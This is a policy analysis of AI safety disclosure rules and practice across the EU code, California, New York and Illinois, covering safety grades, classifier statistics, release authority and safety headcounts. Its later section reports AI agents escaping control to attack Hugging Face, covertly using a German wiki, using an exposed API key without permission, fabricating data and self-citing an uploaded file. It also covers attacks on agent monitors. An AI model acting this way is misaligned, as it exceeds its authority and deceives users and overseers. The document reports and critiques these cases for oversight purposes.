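Of the provisions in the four regimes, Measure 8.2 of the EU chapter comes closest to a rule about safety budgets. Signatories' boards or senior managers have to oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information, to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources must be "appropriate" to the risks. The glossary defines appropriate as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which leaves the amount to the company's judgement.

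The measure sets no minimum allocation and does not require a signatory to report how much it allocated. The framework must describe who is responsible for what, but a company can name a chief risk officer without disclosing how many staff that person has.

Measure 7.3 requires the model report to describe the access and other resources that the company gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. An appendix requires "adequate" compute budgets, staffing and engineering support for these teams. The AI Office receives the description, but the company does not have to include numbers.

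Alder, one of the two invented companies from earlier, writes that its evaluators had enough computing power to repeat every important test. Birch, the other, writes that 12 engineers spent 30 business days and 400,000 chip-hours on the tests. Both describe their resources, but only Birch's description would let the AI Office see next year whether the effort had shrunk. The appendix does give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations.

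Even Birch's figures cover only evaluation, leaving out the people who train the model to refuse requests, build its classifiers and read complaints. The public might not see the figures, because the published summary only has to cover the risk assessment's results and the protections in place. The AI Office could probably get more by asking, because signatories must keep records of the "key decisions" in their risk management and supply them on request. A board's decision on the safety team's budget arguably counts as a key decision.

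### Why the laws focus on catastrophes

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines much of what a large developer has to disclose. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the exclusions, which include risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

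A scam that uses fake bank messages falls well outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If each victim loses $3,000, it would take more than 333,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and a prosecutor would have to treat them all as one incident. A scammer who asks a chatbot for the message and then sends it himself is providing human oversight, so the model has not committed the crime alone. A developer could stop testing for this kind of fraud without having to say so in its transparency report.

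In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and then convened the expert group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. They also say the bill aims to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

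A compute threshold suits that aim fairly well, because only the most capable models are likely to give an expert useful new help with a weapon, and those models usually take the most computing power to train. But a small, cheap model can write a convincing fake message from a bank, so a law that covers only the biggest developers cannot do much to prevent fraud in general. That is a good reason not to rely on SB 53 against fraud, but a weaker reason to exempt the largest developers from reporting on fraud, because their products have so many users that a modest weakness can harm many people.

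The EU's rules go somewhat further. Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, such as threats to public mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a developer could argue that much everyday harm doesn't qualify.

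EU incident reporting covers more ordinary kinds of harm than California's does. A signatory whose chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide would have to tell the AI Office within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. California's rule would apply only if the case also involved something like a loss of control.

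Lawmakers can deal with everyday harms in other laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill Didech introduced in the Illinois House, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. For harms that depend on who is using the product, covering chatbot providers as well makes more sense than covering only the companies that train the largest models.

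### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure think voluntary reporting is too uneven. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers' reporting is "consistent and sufficient". A company that reports voluntarily can stop when the news is bad, which is when outsiders most need the information. The bill's sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Secure AI Project, and labour groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

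There is also a reasonable case for leaving disclosure voluntary. If the main developers already publish most of this information, a law adds paperwork and may change little. Testing methods change within months, and a company can revise a report much faster than a legislature can a statute. Companies may also write less frankly when a regulator can penalise them for misleading statements.

California's lawmakers partly addressed such concerns. California Compute records that late amendments exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law also encourages developers to disclose more than it requires. A more basic weakness of the voluntary approach is that it does nothing about developers that decide not to publish, who may well be the ones outsiders have most reason to worry about.

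Opposition from the largest companies seems to have softened, at least towards laws like these. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's bill, which passed with broad support from both parties. The companies may have accepted that some regulation was coming. A third law much like the first two is also easier for them to comply with than a completely different one.

Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the separate state laws cause. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The text of the laws supports Davis Wright Tremaine on what developers must disclose. If a model deceived its developer in 2027 in a way that counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have 72 hours to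 tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. All three states require much the same facts, so one short report written within 72 hours could satisfy them all.

Differences between state laws could become a real problem later. New York's office can add requirements, and other states may pass laws that differ much more from the existing ones. A company might then have to calculate the same violation rate in several slightly different ways, which would cost money and make the results harder to compare. For now, the burden falls mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford it. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the seven basic items, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

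The people who led drafting of the EU chapter had a similar worry about the EU's lower threshold. In an accompanying statement, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or add capability tests. It is reasonable to require a detailed model report from a company at the frontier, but much less so from one whose model is several years behind.

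Anthropic supported the state laws, but its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its main evidence is the speed of progress, as shown by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model, as long as it describes the model accurately. Anthropic therefore wants the US government to have the power to block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

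Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules that bind its competitors. But the power it proposes could also stop its own releases, so the proposal does more than endorse reporting the company already does. It would also extend disclosure by requiring developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and have an independent evaluator publish a review of them. The company's summary of the plan lists no figures for safety spending, staff or performance by language.

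Anthropic's proposal also opposes letting a federal law override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal itself. Even then, states could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Under these terms, Illinois could require a developer to report how well its chatbot's self-harm safeguards work in Spanish or Polish, regardless of what Congress decided about biological weapons.

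## What to report about safety engineering practice

SB 53 lets developers decide how much detail to give, so a company can comply and still tell outsiders very little about its safety work. The table compares a useful account with an empty one at each step, from identifying a risk to responding when something goes wrong. The phrases in the last column are invented.

| Step | A useful disclosure | An empty one |
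|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could do harm, by what steps, which step the model makes easier, and which risks the company set aside | "We consider a wide range of risks" |
| Evaluation | Model version, effort to draw out its abilities, number of tasks, margin of error, human scores for comparison | "The model performed well on safety benchmarks" |
| Safeguard | Risk with and without it, false alarms, how hard testers tried to beat it | "We use multiple layers of protection" |
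| Release decision | Which result would have stopped the release, who decided, who could overrule them | "Leadership reviewed the findings" |
| Monitoring | Share of use it covers, time from event to alert, share of planted violations it catches | "We monitor for misuse" |
| Rollback | Time needed to withdraw a model, date and result of the last drill | "We can respond rapidly" |
| Incident | Dates of the event, its discovery and the report; harm; cause; what remains unfixed | "We take all incidents seriously" |

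### How nine companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a broad picture of what companies disclose about these steps. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company against absolute standards in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get the overall score. The table shows the overall result and three of the domains.

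| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
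| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The index lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The discrepancy makes little difference because OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing could get the same F as a company that does not test. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's views, such as whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Several reviewers have public positions too, including the founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The grades are a reasonable guide to which companies publish almost nothing, but a weak basis for ranking Anthropic above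 OpenAI. The evidence sheets are more useful because they record what each company disclosed at each step.

### Threat models and evaluations

A threat model describes how harm could come about. To defraud people with fake bank messages, a criminal needs phone numbers, a convincing message and an account to receive the money. A chatbot helps mainly with the message, and it helps most if the criminal writes the victims' language badly. A developer with this threat model would know to test, for example, whether the chatbot will write such messages in Portuguese for someone who gives instructions in English. If the developer publishes the threat model, readers can tell whether the tests match it.

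They can also look for what is missing. One of the index's reviewers criticised even the leading companies for offering "no discussion of how risks are chosen". A developer could easily fix this by listing the risks it considered and set aside, and explaining each choice in a sentence.

An evaluation result applies to the version of the model that the company tested. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. According to its evidence sheets, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said no, because it had made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests. (An appendix also prints Google's answer under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake.) Google chose the survey option for companies that had described all such changes in the model's documentation, but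 then explained that the model card for 3.1 Pro did not mention them and pointed to a fuller report on the previous model. The changes may well have been trivial, but someone who read only the card would not have known about them.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's abilities during testing. Evaluators may give the model software tools, more time to reason or several attempts, or test a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. These choices can greatly change a result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of single attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 12 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on one set of hacking exercises by its chance of success within 12 attempts. Anthropic counted single attempts when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,507 tasks that involved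 reproducing software flaws. Allowing several attempts can be right for modeling an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while counting single attempts can be right if the first failure would raise the alarm. Readers cannot tell which case a percentage describes unless they know how many attempts the model had.

A score is less precise when the test has fewer tasks. One of OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research used 20 problems that had held up its own staff. If a model solved 10 of them, its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 1,507 tasks, a 50% score would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. A small test can still be better than a large one, since 20 real research problems may be more informative than a thousand quiz questions. But the company should report the margin of error next to the score.

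Readers also need a human score for comparison. OpenAI gave 12 scientists with PhDs a test on fixing failed laboratory procedures, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Without that figure, a model's score of 40% would look like a failure, even though it would be higher than most of the experts' scores.

The weakest disclosures give a score without tying it to any consequence. xAI published Grok 4.1's results on biology and hacking tests but assigned the model no risk level, so outsiders can't tell what score would have worried the company. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a hacking benchmark, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this was not part of a risk assessment. The institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations of the models it assessed from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

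None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its assessed model. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe imitation of it, with and without the AI's help. Anthropic had run two on Opus 4.6, the version before its assessed model. A developer can reasonably rely on an earlier trial if the new model is only slightly more capable and the developer names the model used in the trial.

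### A classifier that catches 95% of harmful chats

Safeguard claims often take the form of a single percentage. Suppose a developer reports that its classifier catches 95% of harmful chats. In a million chats, 100 are harmful, and the classifier also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones by mistake:

- Harmful chats flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless chats flagged: 0.5% of 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Total flags: about 5,095
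- Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

The 95% figure is accurate, but more than 98% of the flags are false alarms because harmless chats outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even a very low error rate on the harmless chats produces far more false flags than there are harmful chats.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If software blocks every flagged chat, then in a million chats it stops 95 harmful ones and interrupts 5,000 innocent ones. That may be acceptable for keeping biological weapons out of reach, but it is harder to justify for stopping people from writing rude poems. If staff read each flagged chat first, at three minutes each, a million chats create about 255 hours of reading. A service with 100 million chats a day would need around 3,200 people reading for eight hours every day. With only 50, it would leave most flagged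 chats unread, but the company could still say that its classifier catches 95% of harmful chats.

A developer can reduce reviewers' workload by adding a second, more expensive check. If this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 98% of the false ones, reviewers get about 186 chats per million, nearly half of them harmful. But the two checks together catch only about 86 of the 100 harmful chats, so the developer should no longer claim to catch 95%.

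A useful disclosure about a system that scans chats for harmful content gives the whole system's detection rate, its false alarm rate, the number of chats it scans and an estimate of how many are harmful. Readers can use these figures to calculate what share of flags are false alarms. They also need to know whether a flag blocks the chat or sends it to a person, and how many flags staff read.

The number of harmful chats is the hardest of these to find, because a random sample of 10,000 chats would contain only one harmful chat on average. The developer can instead estimate the number from confirmed flags. If reviewers confirm 95 flags, and the classifier caught 95% of harmful chats in tests, there were probably about 100 harmful chats. But if the tests used old, well-known tricks and real criminals use new ones, the classifier may catch only half of what they write. The same 95 confirmed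 flags would then mean 190 harmful chats, of which the developer missed 95. Developers should therefore describe the test behind any detection rate they report.

The company also needs to say what it does about people who repeatedly try to get past the classifier. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing accounts after a few confirmed flags could do more good than raising the detection rate from 95% to 97%.

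Readers can learn little about misconduct from a count of flags alone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who use its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), explains that a flag means someone should review what the agent did. It does not prove that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. If a developer's flags double from one year to the next, its agents may be behaving worse, or the developer may have made the monitor more sensitive.

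The clearest way to show what safeguards achieve is to report the risk with and without them. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk of its Muse Spark model as high without safeguards and as moderate or lower with them. Readers can see that the case for releasing the model depended on the safeguards, so they know to ask how hard anyone had tried to break them.

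### Who can stop a release

A safety test protects people only if a bad result can change what the developer does. A developer should therefore state in advance which results would delay a release, and report afterwards who made the decision and who could have overruled them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaknesses in this area at most of the companies with published frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of senior executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and xAI does not name a decision-maker.

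Companies can disclose when a decision rests on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research partly because the employee in charge of its safety framework did not think the model could replace senior researchers. A number would be easier to check, but this disclosure is still useful because readers can see how much depends on one person's opinion, and that the person works for the company.

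Readers also need to see how the rules have changed. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework said the company would pause further development or deployment in certain circumstances. The second said only that it might, and the third dropped the commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most severe threshold with one to continue with protections. A company may have good reasons for such changes, since a rule written in 2024 may not suit the models of 2026. But readers who see only the latest version won't know that an earlier one was stricter, so each new version should list what the company removed and why.

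It is more useful for a developer to disclose who has the authority to delay a release than to name its safety teams. OpenAI listed Preparedness first among its safety research teams in its survey answers. In August 2026 the company dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The work may continue as before under another name. Outsiders could tell more easily whether it does if OpenAI had stated which position had the authority to delay a release, and whether anyone still had that authority in September.

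### Monitoring and rollback

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a monitoring system reads the full history of its internal coding agents' work, including their written reasoning, across all standard deployments. That describes coverage better than most disclosures do. But a monitor can read everything and still miss violations, so the company should also plant some and report how many the monitor catches. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Before that test, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it monitored its agents, and readers could not have known about the vulnerabilities.

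If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the developer may need to withdraw the model. The institute asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place:

- a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict a model's capabilities quickly
- a full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
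- 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies

Only the answer in Z.ai's column has all five ticked. OpenAI and Anthropic replied in their own words, and the index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

Z.ai may well have all five measures, but it has not published a safety framework, it received an F for risk assessment, and a ticked box gives outsiders nothing to check. OpenAI's reply is less complete but easier to believe because it cites a real case. In 2025 the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The reply would have been better if it had included how many hours the withdrawal took.

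Developers also have to specify which copies of a model a rollback claim covers. A developer that withdraws a model from its website may still be running it internally, and cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### Models at work inside the company

The Future of Life Institute also asked whether outside experts finished testing a model before or after the company's own staff began to use it widely. OpenAI answered "after" and Meta answered "before". Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify, and Z.ai had not commissioned any outside tests. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins, but gave no such advice to the two companies that had not specified. In a voluntary survey, a company that admits a weakness gets criticised for it, while one that doesn't answer may not. A legal duty to answer would remove the advantage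 of not answering.

Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of questions about internal deployment. They sort the questions into four categories and weigh the benefits and risks of each.

| Category | What to disclose, for example | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones; scores on AI research tasks | Outsiders get early warning of a jump in ability | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
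| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how far an error could spread | Competitors learn how the company works; bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; results of attempts to defeat them | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company is prepared | The company may avoid examining itself too closely |

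Another risk of governance disclosures is that a company with weak rules can point to a competitor with weaker ones and argue that it has no need to improve.

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest a public summary, with the sensitive details going to regulators or trusted outside experts. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports without access to the models, and that they have not estimated how much staff time the reports would take. But much of the material should already exist, because SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

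They single out four questions that they think would reveal a lot while placing little burden on the company. For the first three, the company would describe which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, and which safety measures apply to them. For the fourth, it would state what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and by what method.

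The fourth question is the best because its answer is a number, although a company could easily inflate it. Suppose AI agents at Alder, one of the two invented companies, propose 1,000 changes a week, and an engineer approves each one after 30 seconds. Alder can report that a human expert reviews 100% of changes, even though the work takes little more than eight hours a week. At Birch, engineers review 40% of changes but spend 20 minutes on each and reject one in ten. Birch's figure is lower, but its reviews are far more likely to catch sabotage or a serious mistake. A regulator should therefore also ask for the typical time per review and the number of defects reviewers found. Charnock and colleagues think data on defects may belong in confidential reports, since it could reveal gaps in oversight.

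### OpenAI's incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the company's control during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack in late August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

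Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a traditional security incident. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company had a point. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that agents posting on a dormant wiki do not fit neatly into the EU code's incident categories either, because nobody suffered measurable harm.

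On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and its first six reports. Any employee can flag a possible case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that each case goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones.

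Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that a model that had to find earnings figures for a California county came across an exposed API key (a password that lets one program use another) and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source. In another case, a model had correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size, but the user wanted a citation. The model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.

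Neither case is likely to have caused serious harm, and no AI law would clearly have required OpenAI to report them. They are still worth publishing because other developers can check whether their own models invent sources in the same way, and businesses that rely on an agent's research learn that a citation may lead to a file the agent wrote itself. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report covers what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. OpenAI also publishes cases it has not fully fixed. Previously, it often waited until it had several cases to combine, or put them in the system card for its next model.

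Dates are among the most useful details to report. OpenAI discovered the lake case on 25 May and published it 114 days later. The Indian Express dates what seems to be the same event to October 2025. If it is the same event, the company took about seven months to notice it. Readers can calculate this delay only if a report gives the dates of both the event and its discovery. Over several years, these delays would show whether monitoring was getting faster.

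OpenAI's reports on unexpected AI behaviour do not show how common such behaviour is, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns readers not to use them for that. One report identifies 27 task summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. That would be alarming among 1,000 summaries but much less so among ten million. A report should therefore state how many cases investigators searched, even if the search was too narrow to support a general rate.

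OpenAI's discretion is a more serious weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that shape any incident reporting system, including who reports, who receives the reports and whether anyone enforces the duty. Under OpenAI's framework, the company investigates itself, decides what to publish and faces no penalty for leaving something out. The most serious cases are the ones with no deadline. According to The Korea Times, the Hugging Face attack would have gone onto the slowest track. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. In the meantime, it could publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it investigated and how many it disclosed, so that readers could tell whether six reports came from eight flagged cases or 800.

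Outside investigators would need more than a published report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and make them available on request. An incident may come from the system itself (such as its training data), from its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page) or from the agent's misunderstanding of a request. The model in the lake case may have learned in training that answers with citations score higher, or it may have misunderstood what counts as a source. These two problems need different fixes, and the logs could help an investigator find out which one occurred.

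### Whether detail helps attackers

Disclosing some details would clearly help attackers. A company that published the exact wording that defeats its classifier, or how many flags it takes to close an account, would be showing criminals how to evade its safeguards. Disclosures about internal monitoring need even more care. Anyone can test a public chatbot's defences, but outsiders normally cannot probe the systems that watch a company's own agents, so secrecy protects those systems more. A future model might also learn about its monitors from a public report.

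A developer can often publish a result without the method behind it. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single technique that made GPT-5.5 answer all five test questions about biological risks, and participants had to keep their prompts confidential. OpenAI could still publish how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded.

A test result is nearly useless without a description of the method, because a classifier that stops 95% of clumsy requests may stop very few skilled ones. The developer can describe the kind of attack and the effort behind it without printing any of the prompts. For example, it could report that ten professionals spent two weeks disguising requests as fiction.

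Sometimes the result itself is sensitive. If a company reports that its classifier catches 95% of fraud in English and 40% in Swahili, it tells fraudsters which language to use. But they could probably discover this in an afternoon, while a bank in Nairobi choosing a chatbot might never think to test it, which is a good argument for publishing. If the weakness involves biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, the company should tell the regulator at once and the public after fixing it.

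The objection also applies to only a small part of what a developer should report. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which version the company tested, how many tasks it used, who approved the release or when staff last practised a rollback. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the specific safeguards that catch violations.

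Even those safeguards can benefit from outside scrutiny. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute confidential access to its safeguard prototypes, monitor designs and policy on biological content. OpenAI and Anthropic also let British and American government testers examine unreleased classifiers. The testers found ways to defeat them, including techniques that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

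## Counting money and staff spent on safety

A developer can describe its misuse classifier accurately and still employ only 50 people to read flagged chats when the work needs 3,200. Headcounts and budgets can reveal such a gap. Both numbers depend on several choices the company makes in calculating them, even though they look easier to understand than test results. One of those choices can change the result more than a year of hiring would.

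### What counts as safety work

Some jobs count as safety work under almost any definition. Alignment researchers study how to make a model keep to its intended goals and limits, and evaluators test whether it could help someone build a weapon. Most other jobs serve both safety and the business. Engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests also train it to help with ordinary ones. Trust and safety staff, who review flagged chats and close accounts, protect the company from fraud as well as the public. Policy staff may help a government write a sensible rule and also lobby against other rules.

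Security spending also serves both safety and commercial purposes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters help protect model weights, which criminals could misuse, from hackers. They also help protect the company's trade secrets, so Anthropic would want some of this security even if its models were harmless.

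The company then has to decide how to count people who work on safety for part of the week. It can use full-time equivalents, so that five engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety count as one person. This gives the fairest picture, but it usually relies on managers' estimates, and a manager who knows that the company will publish the figure has a reason to round up. The company could instead count each person once, under their main team. An auditor can easily check this count against the payroll, but it leaves out the five engineers' safety work.

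A budget reflects pay as well as headcount. Suppose Cedar, an invented AI developer with 2,000 employees, spends $40 million a year on 40 alignment researchers and $32 million on trust and safety, which has 80 employees and 400 contractors. Trust and safety has 12 times as many people as alignment research, but its budget is 20% smaller. A budget may also include software, fees for outside testers, and compute, which is expensive enough to need a separate count.

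### How one company gets from 3% to 42%

Cedar's safety share (safety staff divided by total staff) depends mostly on how "safety staff" is defined. Each row of the table uses the same 2,000 employees on the same day.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers and dangerous-capability evaluators | 60 | 3% |
| Also staff who work on refusal training, classifiers, and trust and safety | 200 | 10% |
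| Also security and policy staff | 340 | 17% |
| Also a tenth of the time of 500 other engineers | 390 | 19.5% |
| The same, but with all 500 engineers counted as whole people | 840 | 42% |

Cedar could defend any of the first four figures. The last is misleading, although Cedar could still truthfully say that 42% of its employees "work on safety".

The share also depends on who is counted in the total. If 800 of Cedar's employees are researchers and engineers, its 60 alignment researchers and evaluators make up 7.5% of technical staff but only 3% of all staff. Contractors can distort the share even more. If Cedar added its 400 contract reviewers to the 390 safety staff but left them out of the total, its share would roughly double to 39.5%.

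### The Glass.ai estimate

None of the largest developers publishes a headcount that would answer such questions. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked them for staff numbers, and when they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Its estimate appeared in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which Mint republished. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

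Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, covering aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure, and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It misses people who have no public profile or who describe their work vaguely. Many researchers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", which covers many kinds of work. Glass.ai tried to include the relevant ones, but it can't have found them all. But Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Many of those people would not appear in a count of employees.

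OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. xAI did not reply. According to Mint, Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

Anthropic may well be right that 119 was materially too low. At Cedar, counting the part-time work of other engineers adds 50 full-time equivalents, and a LinkedIn search would probably miss all of them. But Anthropic can count the people whose main job is reducing risks, and it must have had at least a rough idea of the true number to know that 119 was materially too low.

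A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It is meant to count teams that work full time on technical safety research, and it partly infers their size from their publications. Its total for the whole field, including universities and non-profits, is 604. Glass.ai's 373 people at four companies would make up more than 60% of that. The companies may have hired quickly between the two counts, but most of the difference is more likely due to the counts covering different jobs.

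### Team names instead of numbers

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies directly for its Summer 2026 index. It asked each company to name its technical safety research teams, describe their work, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each team. Companies had to count each person once, under their primary team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. This is a good question, and a company could probably answer it from its payroll records in a day.

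Only Z.ai gave a number in its answers. It reported "10+" technical staff on one team, the Safety Center, which could mean 11 people or 60. Z.ai described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as classifiers and defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so the number does not cover longer-term research.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and alignment evaluations. Anthropic named four teams "and more" and linked to their websites, and Meta named its teams and linked to a safety report. The index shows no answer from Google DeepMind. xAI did not return the survey. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, although Glass.ai had included the company in its count.

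A list of team names shows which subjects a company works on, but a team can keep its name after losing most of its staff. Work can also continue after a team's name disappears, so headcounts from before and after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team would have helped outsiders tell whether the work had shrunk.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

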